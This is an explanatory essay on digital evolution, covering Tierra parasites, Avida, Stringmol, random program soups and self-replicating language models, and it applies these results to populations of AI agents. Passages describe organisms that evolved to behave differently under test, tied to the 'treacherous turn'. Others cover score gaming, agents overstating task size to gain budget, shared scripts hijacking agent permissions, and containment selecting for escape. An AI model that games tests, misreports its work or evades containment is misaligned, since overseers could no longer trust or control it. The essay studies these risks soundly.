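In some runs, hosts with 79 instructions became resistant to parasites. When Ray put a parasite between two of these hosts, it left a few offspring and then its line died out. The same parasite persisted indefinitely when its neighbours were ancestors. Resistant hosts kept parasites out for long periods, but some parasites eventually overcame the resistance. Ray tested 15 types of 51-instruction parasite against one resistant host, and one type persisted. *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* (Ray, 1994) explains that parasites can overcome this resistance by measuring themselves again before each replication. This suggests that resistant hosts corrupt the address and length in the parasite's registers.

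Other hosts, called hyper-parasites, used the parasites' processors to copy themselves. The hyper-parasite that Ray analyzed differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions, and two of the changes let it capture a parasite's processor. Its copying routine jumps to its own reproduction loop instead of returning to the caller, so a parasite's processor that enters the routine never returns to the parasite's code. The hyper-parasite also measures itself again after each replication, which loads its own address and length into whichever processor is running the code. The captured processor therefore copies the parasite once and the hyper-parasite from then on. With two processors, a hyper-parasite can produce two offspring at the same time, as Ray's *hyper-parasites* (1996) illustrates. After hyper-parasites evolved, the parasites went extinct.

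That left a population of closely related hyper-parasites, and programs that could reproduce only in groups evolved among them. One of these, 61 instructions long, jumps to a label at the end of a program when it needs to measure itself again. If a similar program sits just before it in memory, the processor jumps to the label at the end of that neighbour and runs on into the start of the original program. Without such a neighbour, the replication fails. Ray suggests that group members gained by being shorter, since they could use labels of three instructions instead of four and make some labels serve two purposes. He also points to their relatedness, which matters here because a neighbour that is nearly the same program has the right label.

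Then cheaters invaded the groups. A cheater with only 27 instructions sits between two group members. A processor passing from the end of one member to the start of the next runs the cheater's code on the way. That code loads the cheater's address and length into the registers and then skips the next member's self-measurement, so that member copies the cheater.

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reports that the whole succession took about a billion executed instructions. He worked out the mechanisms by dissecting individual programs, and says only that resistance arose in some runs and that hyper-parasites sometimes did. The succession is therefore good evidence of what selection can find, but little evidence of how often it does so.

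### Why parasites decline when hosts become scarce

A parasite's advantage shrinks as it spreads, because it needs a host within reach. Suppose its search covers 10 other programs and a share $h$ of the population are hosts, scattered at random. Its call then succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-h)^{10}.$$

A parasite that can copy itself 1.76 times as fast as a host reproduces faster overall only if more than 57 percent of its calls succeed, which requires $h$ to be above 8 percent. Failed calls also cause errors, which move the parasite up the reaper's queue, so it dies sooner.

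When Ray switched off mutation and made every organism breed true, the two populations went up and down in the cycles that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra had described for predators and prey. A simple version of their model has $H$ hosts and $P$ parasites. In each round, hosts grow by 10 percent but lose ground in proportion to how often the two types meet, while parasites grow with those meetings and 20 percent of them die:

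$$\Delta H = 0.1H - 0.001HP, \qquad \Delta P = 0.001HP - 0.2P.$$

Parasites increase whenever there are more than 200 hosts, and hosts increase whenever there are fewer than 100 parasites. These numbers are invented, but they show how the two populations cycle.

| Hosts | Parasites | Change in hosts | Change in parasites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50 | +15 | +5 |
| 300 | 150 | −15 | +15 |
| 100 | 150 | −5 | −15 |
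| 100 | 50 | +5 | −5 |

Each row leads towards the next, and the last leads back to the first. In the second row, hosts are declining but still common enough for parasites to keep spreading, so the parasites become more numerous than the hosts can support.

Hosts become scarcer when parasites can search more programs. If a search covered 50 programs instead of 10, parasites would keep their advantage until hosts fell below 1.7 percent.

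Parasites can also keep a population diverse. Ray started one soup with hosts of 20 different sizes, and after 30 million instructions only the eight smallest were left. When he repeated the run with one type of parasite added, 16 types survived, including the parasite. Ray's evidence is this single comparison. Ecologists know of similar cases in which a predator stops the strongest competitor from crowding out the rest.

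### How the processor-time rule changed the winners

The parasites' speed advantage depends on how Tierra's slicer divides processor time. The slicer can give every organism equally long turns, or make the length of a turn depend on the organism's size. The middle column below uses the instruction counts from above, 813 per offspring for the host and about 463 for the parasite.

| Length of a turn | Parasite's speed relative to host's | What Ray saw under this kind of rule |
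|---|---|---|
| Equal for all | 1.8 | Many small parasites, and self-copying programs as short as 22 instructions |
| Proportional to size | 1.0 | Sizes in the 80s for a long time, then a sudden move to 400–800 |
| Rising faster than size (here, with its square) | 0.6 | Growth into the upper hundreds, and in one run past 23,000 |

Under the proportional rule, a parasite saves no time by being short, because its turns shrink along with its code. This may be why the rich ecology of parasites and hosts is associated with rules that favour small programs. Ray studied ecology in detail only under those rules.

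Favouring larger programs is risky when the error rate per instruction stays the same, because longer programs are less likely to be copied exactly. At Ray's usual rates, only about 37 to 67 percent of the copies of a 1,000-instruction program are exact, compared with 92 to 97 percent for the ancestor. Two populations under the proportional rule died out soon after their dominant size rose to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray thinks programs of that length could probably no longer reproduce accurately.

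The proportional rule also had a loophole, because turn length depended on the size of a program's memory block and not on the code inside it. Block size was a good measure of program length for the ancestor, but after 15 billion instructions, one run had evolved a 36-instruction program that requested 72 instructions' worth of memory for each offspring. This gave the program twice the processor time it would have had with a block that fit its code. Its copying loop counted down two steps for each instruction copied, so it still stopped at the right place.

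Ray later let organisms create additional processes that work in parallel. Thearling and Ray (1994), in *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life*, found that selection increased the number of parallel processes. The ancestral organism in these experiments split the copying between two processes, and its descendants used four and eventually 16, the maximum allowed. They also divided the copying evenly, including when the program's length was not a multiple of the number of processes.

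### Is this specific to Tierra?

Parasites also appear in systems with very different rules. In Stringmol, an artificial chemistry developed at the University of York, molecules are strings of symbols that act as programs. When two strings bind, one runs its program and copies the other. In *Diversity From a Monoculture*, Hickinbotham, Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 trials that started with a hand-designed 65-symbol replicator. Strings decayed at random, copying was slightly imperfect, and any two strings could meet.

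All 1,000 populations died out, most often after about 750,000 time steps. The usual cause was a parasite, a string that couldn't copy anything but that replicators copied faster than they copied one another. A new replicator that the parasite couldn't bind to appeared in time in only two trials. In 30 trials, the population came to depend on strings that could not copy themselves but copied each other. The partnership the researchers describe in most detail lasted about 3 million time steps before a parasite ended it.

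Parasites are more destructive in Stringmol than in Tierra, partly because a Stringmol replicator cannot copy another replicator while it is copying a parasite. A Tierra parasite has its own processor, and any number of parasites can run the same host's code. Stepney and Hickinbotham (2021), in *What is a Parasite?*, report that extinction is not inevitable when strings react only with neighbours on a grid. They also warn against permanently labelling a string as a parasite, since it may be a parasite with one partner and a replicator with another.

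Both systems start with a replicator that somebody designed. Each run in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) starts instead with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes, which run as programs in a language with ten instructions. In each round, the computer pairs the strings at random, joins each pair, runs it as one program that can rewrite itself, and splits it again. Nothing rewards copying, but within 16,000 rounds self-replicating programs had taken over in 40 percent of 1,000 runs. Takeovers were about as common when the researchers turned off random mutation, so they concluded that the replicators came mainly from programs rewriting themselves and one another.

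Replicators can arise from such rewriting, but later work showed that a well-tuned random search finds them faster. The 2024 experiments detected replicators by how far the soup could be compressed, which reveals a takeover but not a replicator's first appearance. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on the 2024 paper, tested directly whether each program could copy itself repeatedly. In the interacting soup, the first replicator appeared after about 5 million programs on average. Sampling bytes uniformly at random took 29 million programs, but this fell to 450,000 when half the bytes were instructions, and to 94,000 after one more adjustment. These two faster searches were tuned by people who knew which bytes were useful. Interaction is still necessary for a takeover, because a replicator can spread only by overwriting other programs.

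Whether replicators emerge also depends on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw none after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they wrote by hand was 60 bytes long. A modified version of the language allowed a 25-byte replicator, but none emerged there either. Replicators placed in either soup often took over quickly, so the obstacle was finding the first one. Shorter replicators are more likely to arise by chance. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had also found self-replicating programs by random search, in Lisp.

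Self-replication can also interfere with a soup designer's goal before any parasites appear. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave 32-byte programs mathematical tasks. Solving a task made a program more likely to interact with others, but programs still had to evolve a way to copy themselves. The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. The number recovered when new replicators evolved that needed only a few bytes for copying, leaving room for a solution. When the researchers removed the instruction these compact replicators relied on, a different compact design evolved, though more slowly.

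### What the rules allowed and what selection found

Ray didn't program parasitism into Tierra, but his rules made it easy to evolve. Programs could run their neighbours' code, labels could match across program boundaries, and each processor kept its own registers while running another program's routine. If programs had been unable to run their neighbours' code, the 45-instruction program could not have reproduced. Ray's choice of labels also helped it appear quickly, since 1100 and 1110 are one mutation apart.

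Programs then evolved to use these rules in ways Ray had not planned, such as capturing a parasite's processor or requesting twice the memory they needed. But evolution doesn't necessarily produce everything the rules permit. Ray split the ancestor into two programs that replicated together but not alone, and he didn't know whether such a partnership had ever evolved on its own.

In the random soups, a program can write over its partner, so a successful replicator replaces the other program instead of using its copying routine. In general, selection favors programs that exploit whatever access the rules give them. Parasites like Tierra's specifically need access to useful code that other programs carry. *Informational parasites in code evolution* (Burgos and Polani, 2015) identifies a related weakness in communication, where a parasite can also interpret a code that all agents share.

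### What this predicts for agents that share resources

Digital organisms evolved to exploit two resources, processor time and code (Ray 1996, *Ecological Evolution*). Agents share close equivalents of both. For a Tierra-style parasite to evolve, another agent must supply a resource, the parasite must be able to use it without permission, and what the parasite saves by doing so must help its own inherited material get copied. The predictions below follow from that mechanism and don't apply to disposable subagents, which pass nothing on.

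Shared memory is the most exposed to free-riding. Suppose that in the bug-fixing company, writing good notes takes a tenth of a subagent's time, every subagent can read the notes, and the company copies the templates whose subagents fix the most bugs. Subagents that skip the notes fix ten bugs for every nine fixed by those that write them, so their template spreads. This could end worse than in Tierra, where a host always has its own copying routine and so gains an advantage when such routines become scarce. A shortage of shared notes hurts writers and non-writers equally, so the writers remain at a disadvantage.

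Populations in which agents take other agents' outputs should behave more like Tierra. An agent that submits another's bug fix as its own can do well if the company checks only whether the fix works. But as such agents become more common, there are fewer fixes to take, while agents that do original work still have their own. The two types could then coexist, or their numbers could rise and fall in cycles.

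Using a search engine that the company provides to all its agents exploits no other agent. A script that one lineage maintains and others run is much closer to the host's copying routine, and it carries the same risk for the agent that runs it. The script runs with that agent's permissions and budget, so it could use them to spread the lineage that maintains it, as a hyper-parasite uses a captured processor to copy itself. Shared notes also carry this risk if agents follow instructions in them.

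Delegated budgets correspond to processor time. A subagent that spends its parent's budget leaves less for the parent's other work, much as a Stringmol parasite occupies a replicator. Notes differ because an agent can read one and leave it available to others. If an orchestrator gives each subagent a budget in proportion to the task size it reports, templates that lead subagents to overstate that size should spread, like the 36-instruction program that requested room for 72. If each additional subagent brings its own budget, selection should favour templates that create as many subagents as the system allows.

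## Organisms that behaved differently under test

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, once tried to stop his organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant and deleted the fast ones. Lehman and colleagues include the episode in their collection of first-hand accounts. Ofria was studying how organisms adapt to high mutation rates, particularly whether they become robust, so that fewer mutations do harm. But organisms in Avida can also gain from performing rewarded logic functions, and *Evolution of genome size in asexual populations* (2015) notes that selection for these is strong. Ofria wanted to hold speed constant to study robustness separately.

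### Three attempts to hold speed constant

After every mutation, Ofria's system paused the run and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and left the rest in the population. Avida researchers were used to examining mutants in isolation. For *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, they did this with every possible single mutation of a genome, but only to classify the mutations.

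Replication rates stayed flat at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He found that the test environment gave organisms the same input numbers every time. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers and to replicate quickly otherwise. They passed the test because a halted organism is no faster than its parent. This behavior could evolve without any organism knowing about the test, because the system deleted mutants that were fast on all inputs and kept any that happened to be fast only on inputs not used in the test.

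Avida organisms can also evolve to halt in response to other conditions. Beckmann, McKinley and Ofria (2007) found that a slowly diminishing resource could lead populations to evolve adaptive sleep, even though sleeping organisms missed opportunities.

Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could then replicate faster.

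His third measure worked. He tracked replication rates along each lineage and removed, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

This is a first-hand anecdote that nobody has published as a controlled study. The account doesn't give the number of runs, the mutation rate or the code of the organisms that evolved. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists and chose the best from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often such things happen. Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, connects the episode to research that Wilke and colleagues published in 2001, but he relies on Lehman and colleagues' account, so his isn't independent evidence. Papers usually report only the experiments that worked, so episodes like this one rarely appear in them. The story is good evidence that random mutation can find a way around a test, but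 weaker evidence that the third measure would work elsewhere.

### Why it paid to be fast some of the time

A simplified model explains the first two failures. Suppose a slow organism reproduces at rate 1 and a fast one at rate $1+b$. An organism shows the fast behaviour with probability $p_{\text{test}}$ in the test and $p_{\text{real}}$ in the real environment, and any organism that is fast in the test dies. Its expected reproduction is then

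$$W = (1-p_{\text{test}})(1+b\,p_{\text{real}}).$$

If the test always uses the same inputs, an organism can reproduce slowly on those inputs and quickly on all others. With $b=3$, it reproduces at rate 4, the same as it would without a test.

Random inputs make the two probabilities equal, so that

$$W(p) = (1-p)(1+bp) = 1+(b-1)p-bp^2 .$$

This is highest at $p=(b-1)/2b$. With $b=3$, the best $p$ is 1/3. Such an organism passes the test two times out of three and then reproduces at rate 2, for an average of 4/3, compared with 1 for an organism that is never fast and 0 for one that is always fast. Randomizing the inputs therefore cuts the advantage from 300 percent to 33 percent, which fits Ofria's experience that randomizing helped but didn't solve the problem. In this model, occasional speed is an advantage only if $b$ is greater than 1, meaning that the fast behaviour more than doubles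 the reproduction rate.

A 33 percent advantage is still large. Avida worlds often hold 3,600 organisms. Starting from a single organism, a variant with this advantage would grow to half the population in about 28 generations, unless it died out by chance early on. A variant that recognized the test would take about six.

Ofria could also have tested each organism several times. The chance of passing $k$ independent tests is $(1-p)^k$, so the best $p$ falls to $(b-k)/(b(k+1))$, or to zero once $k$ reaches $b$.

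| Check, with $b=3$ | Best strategy | Expected reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| One test, same inputs every time | Fast everywhere except in the test | 4.00 |
| One test, random inputs | Fast 1/3 of the time | 1.33 |
| Two tests, random inputs | Fast 1/9 of the time | 1.05 |
| Three or more tests, random inputs | Never fast | 1.00 |
| Removal in the real environment | Never fast | 1.00 |

Repeating a test that organisms can recognize achieves nothing, since they pass it every time.

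The model overstates the test's effectiveness because it assumes that every newborn is tested. Ofria tested only mutants, so exact copies of an organism that had passed went unchecked. If a share $u$ of newborns face one random test, a newborn survives with probability $1-up$, and selection favours occasional fast behaviour whenever $b$ is greater than $u$. When half of newborns are mutants, the fast behaviour only has to raise reproduction by more than 50 percent, and with $b=3$ the best $p$ rises from 1/3 to 5/6.

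The third measure avoids these problems because it has no separate test that an organism could recognize or pass by luck. Any organism that replicates quickly to gain an advantage triggers its own removal. If it is removed before it makes the extra copies, its expected reproduction is $1-p$, which is highest when $p$ is zero.

Ofria's task was easier because he cared about replication itself, which a program can count. The bug-fixing company could likewise track how fast each notes file spreads, and this would flag the careless file B, which leaves 30 percent more copies. But it would also flag a file that spread just as fast because it was better. In addition, the method acts only once an organism is about to outpace its ancestors in the real environment, which is acceptable in a simulation but much less so where a single failure could be a disaster.

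### When a test selects for passing the test

The same thing can happen wherever the test is separate from the environment that decides reproduction, passing brings more descendants than failing, and offspring inherit the behaviour. Suppose the company admits a new notes file only after a subagent has used it to fix twenty standard bugs carefully, then copies the files whose subagents fix the most real bugs. The most successful file will be one that leads to careful work on bugs like the standard twenty and hasty work on the rest. Nobody has to design the file to do this. If the company deleted every file each morning, later files could not inherit this behaviour. If it chose which files to copy using only the test, hasty work on real bugs would bring no advantage.

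*Robot Evolution* proposes a center that would build all new robots and could test them for safety before release. How the center chooses designs to copy would determine whether this favours robots that are safe only in the center. If it copies whichever released robots did best outside, robots that behave differently after release could be copied more often.

The same goes for AI developers who test models before release and base later models on those that do well with users. Muehlhauser compares Ofria's organisms to the "treacherous turn" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014, in which an AI system behaves well in a controlled environment so that people will release it. Bostrom's system understands its situation and plans ahead. Ofria's organisms did neither, so this kind of failure can happen without planning. But the episode isn't evidence that AI systems would plan to behave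 this way. Harris's result that selection can favour deceiving evaluators doesn't depend on planning either.

### High scores without the intended result

In Ofria's experiment, the test was separate from the process by which organisms reproduced. Often, though, the test score decides which candidates get copied, and candidates then evolve ways to raise it without doing the intended task. Lehman and colleagues think this is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers.

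GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs and favours candidates that pass more tests. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program, their tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg evolved a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score. When all candidates have the same score, the covariance in the Price equation is zero, so selection stops. The researchers learned what had happened only when they inspected the programs by hand. They eventually got working repairs by changing the scores or forbidding certain behaviours.

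Correcting a score can also open a new loophole. Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Most successful creatures were about 15 centimeters tall and jumped about 7 centimeters, but some were tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures now improved their scores nearly tenfold, which suggested excellent jumping. When Krcah watched them move, he saw that they had a heavy head on a long pole and toppled over head first, swinging the foot of the pole high into the air.

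Randomization sometimes solves the problem completely. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Evolution produced high-scoring networks that had almost no connections and ignored the objects. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could score well by eating every second object. Presenting them in random order fixed this. It worked better than randomization in Avida because a network that learned could now outscore one that guessed, so selection favoured the learning the researchers wanted. In Avida, randomizing the inputs in Ofria's test didn't reduce the advantage of replicating quickly outside it.

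### Does imperfect containment select for escape?

In a passage quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect measure for containing evolving AI systems puts the strongest selection pressure on getting around it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* compares this to bacteria and pests rapidly evolving resistance to antibiotics and pesticides.

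To see when this holds, suppose containment removes a share $c$ of ordinary programs' copies and none of an escaping variant's, while the ability to escape costs that variant a share $k$ of its copies. The escaping variant's fitness relative to the others is

$$\frac{1-k}{1-c}.$$

If escaping reduces a variant's copies by 10 percent, this ratio is 1.8 when containment removes half of all copies and 90 when it removes 99 percent. Stricter containment therefore favours escape more strongly, as long as some variant can escape it. But if containment removes only 5 percent, the ratio is 0.95 and the escaping variant declines. Even without the 10 percent reduction, its advantage would be about 5 percent, far less than the 30 percent that file B gains from careless work, so the pressure to escape is not always the strongest.

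The claim also fails if escape isn't heritable. A disposable subagent might get around a restriction, but if it passes nothing on, its success doesn't affect later subagents. Rana and Singh argue that regulators need a reproducible way to tell whether a deployment can evolve before they try to control its replication. Some medical researchers have tried to weaken resistance at its source, and Baker's *Battling Evolution to Fight Antibiotic Resistance* describes interest in drugs that drastically slow bacterial mutation. Resistance to a new antibiotic typically appears within four years, and doctors reported it for penicillin even before large-scale use began in 1942.

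A contained population may also die out before an escaping variant appears. Suppose one copy in a million can escape, and containment reduces each of 1,000 programs to an average of half a copy per round. The population will make only about 1,000 more copies before it dies out, so the chance that any of them escapes is about 0.1 percent. If each program still leaves one copy per round, the population persists, and an escaping variant appears about once every 1,000 rounds. Imperfect containment can therefore succeed if it shrinks the population fast enough. *Steering and controlling evolution* (Lässig, Mustonen and Nourmohammad, 2023) includes suppressing escape among the established aims of controlling pathogens and cancer. Containment would be less likely to succeed with agents that deliberately edit their own notes, since they might find an escape much sooner than random mutation would.

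Boudry accepts that attempts to eradicate freely reproducing AI systems would select for evasion, but he expects an arms race rather than certain defeat. He cites computer viruses, some of which alter their own code, and the defenders who have kept updating their tools for decades. The calculations above hold containment fixed. A defender who changes the containment measure can remove the advantage of variants adapted to the old one, as Ofria did with his halting organisms by changing the test inputs.

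## What happens to inherited traits that nothing selects for

Suppose some of the bug-fixing company's notes files include the line "ask a person before deleting customer data". Hardly any bugs involve customer data, so files with the line leave about as many copies as files without it. Selection neither keeps nor removes the line, so whether it survives depends on luck and on how accurately agents pass on their notes.

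Copying errors, or mutations, enter through the second term of the Price equation. Copy fidelity is the share of offspring with no such errors. Suppose agents hand a file to their successors every night, and one handover in a hundred loses a particular line. If nobody restores it, about 37 percent of files still have the line after 100 nights, and about 5 percent after 300.

The line can also disappear when agents copy perfectly, through the chance variation described earlier, which biologists call drift. If the company keeps ten files and picks at random which to copy, a line that starts in nine of them has a one-in-ten chance of eventually disappearing. If the line starts in 9,000 of 10,000 files, the chance is the same, but the process takes about a thousand times as long.

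Selection for something else can also remove an unused trait. *The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper, 2014) discusses both kinds of loss in bacteria grown on glucose for 50,000 generations. Mutation and drift can erode abilities the bacteria no longer use, but earlier in the experiment most changes were side effects of selection. The company's line could also disappear as a side effect if agents shorten their notes to save time.

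### The error threshold

Selection can hold a useful sequence together, because damaged copies leave fewer descendants. There is a limit to this, which Manfred Eigen derived in 1971 for self-replicating molecules. Suppose an intact sequence leaves $A$ copies for every one that a damaged version leaves, and a share $Q$ of its copies are exact. If nothing repairs the damage, the intact sequence persists only if

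$$AQ > 1.$$

If each of a text's $L$ lines has a probability $u$ of being miscopied, the fraction of exact copies is $Q=(1-u)^L$. With 100 lines and a 1 percent error rate, only 37 percent of copies are exact, so the intact text must leave more than 2.7 times as many copies as the damaged versions to persist. At the same error rate, a 30 percent advantage, like that of file B, would preserve a text of at most 26 lines. The maximum length is roughly $(\ln A)/u$, where $A$ is the ratio of copies left by the intact text to copies left by a damaged one, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows a text about ten times as long.

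This creates a puzzle about the origin of life, known as Eigen's paradox. Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011) explain in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* that the first replicating molecules would have been too short to encode the machinery for copying themselves more accurately.

Tejero and colleagues argue that selection still acts beyond the threshold, but favours the damaged versions because further mutations harm them less. This contrasts with the threshold's occasional description as the point where mutation overpowers selection. In *Quasispecies Made Simple*, Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) generalise the comparison by multiplying each type's number of offspring by the share that are free of mutations. The type with the higher product outcompetes the other. Extinction is a separate outcome that occurs when no type leaves, on average, at least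 one exact copy of itself.

The outcome also depends on whether damaged versions can reproduce. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* (Wilke, 2005) cites a proof that Eigen's threshold doesn't exist if some mutants are lethal, since dead mutants can't displace the intact type. Bull and colleagues define the threshold more loosely and find one in a model where some mutants die. Among agents, a notes file with a garbled line usually still works, so damaged files can displace intact ones, but a program with a garbled line often won't run. Too many errors in programs are therefore more likely to shrink the population until it dies out, which biologists call mutational meltdown.

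### Survival of the flattest

If copying errors are common, a slow type that tolerates them can beat a fast type that doesn't. Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) showed this in Avida in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant organism from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers made only these 12 pairs compete, at a range of mutation rates. In all 12, the slower organism won once the rate was high enough.

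The name "survival of the flattest" comes from picturing fitness as height in a landscape, where similar genomes lie close together. The fast organisms sit on a narrow peak, so most mutations greatly reduce their fitness. The slow organisms that outcompeted them sit on a lower but flatter hill, where mutations do less harm.

An invented example gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose a fast type makes 1.5 copies for each one that a slow type makes, but 80 percent of mutations kill the fast type and only 40 percent kill the slow one. With an average of $U$ mutations per copy, the surviving copies are in proportion to

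$$1.5\,e^{-0.8U} \quad\text{and}\quad e^{-0.4U}.$$

The slow type wins when $U$ is above about 1. At two mutations per copy, it leaves about 50 percent more survivors than the fast type.

Wilke describes later experiments with digital organisms in which the flatter type consistently won even in populations of only 250. In 2005 he knew of no experiment that clearly showed the effect in RNA viruses, but *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* notes that researchers have since extended the Avida work to phage, the viruses that infect bacteria.

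In the bug-fixing company, the narrow peak might be a terse notes file in which every line matters, and the flat hill might be a wordy file that states each important instruction three times. The terse file is quicker to read and might lead to more fixes, but if agents garble their notes often enough, the wordy file should still outcompete it.

### Why selection lowers mutation rates too far

Mutation rates can themselves evolve. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (2008), Clune, Misevic and colleagues first looked for the rate that produced the fittest Avida populations in the long run. They ran 50 populations of 3,600 organisms at each of 15 fixed rates for about 15,000 generations. The best rate was about 4.6 mutations per copy of a 100-instruction genome, so only about 1 percent of copies were exact.

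In the next experiment, organisms inherited their mutation rate, with small random changes. The rates ended up far below the best fixed rate of 4.6, whether they started at 10 or at 0.001. Populations that started at 10 passed through the best rate on their way down. Their typical final fitness was about $10^{4.6}$ times the ancestor's, compared with $10^{14.5}$ at the best fixed rate. Changing the ancestor, the environment or the way mutation rates varied did not change the conclusion.

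Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and they affect an organism's offspring immediately, whereas a helpful mutation may take hundreds of generations to appear. Clune and colleagues had organisms with the mutation rate that was best in the long term compete against otherwise identical organisms that never mutated. The organisms that never mutated eliminated their competitors in all 50 contests, each in under 40 generations, even though they could no longer adapt.

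How close evolved mutation rates come to the best rate depends on how hard improvements are to find. In a simplified version of Avida where each helpful step was available on its own, evolved rates were close to the best rate. They fell too low when organisms had to pass through several harmful changes to reach an improvement. The decline also reinforces itself, because organisms with fewer mutations wait longer for the next helpful one.

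If most edits do harm, a line like "copy this file word for word" should spread among agents' notes. But a language model edits deliberately, and if most of its edits help, lineages that keep editing should do better.

### Language models that build their own offspring

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested several of these ideas in language models. Most of the models are tiny, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights. Each has a genome, a string of text that is both a program and training data.

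A program called the box runs the genome in a sandbox. The genome writes a training script, which trains a new model to output the genome when given the prompt "Let there be life!". The box then gives the new model this prompt and samples its reply one byte at a time. The reply is the next generation's genome. Sampling is partly random, so the model sometimes gets a byte wrong, and these errors are the mutations. Offspring cannot read their parent's files, so they inherit only what the genome contains.

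The first ancestor was 1,791 bytes of code. Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. The rest were dead, because nearly any change to working code breaks it. One mutant saved its model under a misspelled name, so the box didn't find it. Hintze then added comments, which the computer ignores, so changing them doesn't break the code. In one mutant, "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the change.

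To see whether selection could improve copying, he built a deliberately poor replicator that made exact copies of itself only 5.5 percent of the time. Its training settings depended on 48 comment lines, so a mutation could alter the settings without breaking the program. Each of 100 organisms received the same amount of compute and used whatever remained after its own training to produce offspring. The ancestor could produce 24, of which one or two would be exact copies. For three generations, only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms were viable. Two mutations then spread through the population, one that made the network slightly wider and one that raised its learning rate. By generation 16, copy fidelity was 92 percent.

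In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how little they trained. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained took 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population died out in generation 18. The amount of training had been a reasonable proxy for fitness until a variant reduced it by not learning its own genome. Each of these outcomes comes from a single population, so they don't show how often such outcomes occur.

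### What the lineages kept and what they lost

Hintze followed single lineages because running a whole population for hundreds of generations would have taken too many resources. Each lineage continued at each step with the fittest offspring the box had tested. One lineage carried a story, another 100 facts, and a third a controller for a simple game in which an agent catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. The controller was a table of 64 letters, and the score depended on the game only in this third lineage.

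| Material in the genome | Did the score depend on it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Game controller | Yes | Handled 47.5 percent of trials correctly at first and all of them by step 107 |
| 100 facts | No | 26 lines had changed after 300 steps, and the model answered 84 questions instead of 100 |
| Story | Only through the cost of copying it | Shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes, losing its title |
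| Code that varies the controller | Not directly | By step 97 it could no longer write three of its twelve letters |

The facts decayed slowly. Over 300 steps, 26 of the 100 lines changed, or about one in a thousand per step. At that rate, half would have changed after about 690 steps. Most of the damage was in the questions. In one, "Sporo played at Wimbledon?" replaced the original wording.

Selection may well have favoured the two deletions that accounted for most of the story's shrinkage, because they made every later copy cheaper and fitness in that lineage depended partly on cost. The same lineage cut its cost per copy more than 20,000-fold. In the process it lost the network's attention layer, which relates different parts of a text to each other and wasn't needed to recite a fixed string.

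The controller improved about as fast as in a simulation that mutated the table directly, without a language model. That speed came from the genome's design. During training, the ancestor's code replaced about one in 16 controller letters with a random one, so offspring varied a lot in the controller and very little elsewhere. On average, 16 of 20 offspring were identical to their parent outside the controller.

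### When weights are the genome, and when a model teaches its child

In another set of experiments, offspring inherited their parent's weights instead of a text. The weights produced a short program that copied them with small random changes. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestor handled half the trials in the block-catching game correctly, and the survivors averaged only 57 to 60 percent.

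Copying code made up 70 percent of the program, so most mutations that changed the program hit code the lineage needed to continue. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out in a mutational meltdown. Twelve others survived because mutation stopped. In each, the characters "#0" had appeared in the middle of the line that alters the weights, turning the rest of that line into a comment. Offspring were then exact copies of their parents, so none died from a bad mutation, but evolution also stopped. In 80 further populations, offspring identical to their parent had zero fitness, and all 80 populations died out.

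A full-sized language model can't output everything it has learned as one string, so Hintze also tried having a parent teach its child. The parent was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small pretrained model with 0.6 billion weights. It generated text, and a new model with random weights learned to match its predictions. After two billion tokens (word fragments), the child copied the genome almost perfectly but recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on seven benchmarks. One fitted curve levels off at about 41 percent, but a straight line fits just as well, so it is unclear whether more teaching would close the gap.

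Training that child took about two days on a rented data-centre chip or three on a consumer graphics card. Training a population of 100 better-taught children, with ten billion tokens each, would take about four and a half years on one consumer card. This rules out evolution by teaching for a hobbyist with a capable model, at least for now. A large developer has far more chips, but its models also take far more computation to teach. Copying a weight file takes little computation at any size, but the copies are exact, so copying alone produces no evolution.

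### What this predicts for safety instructions

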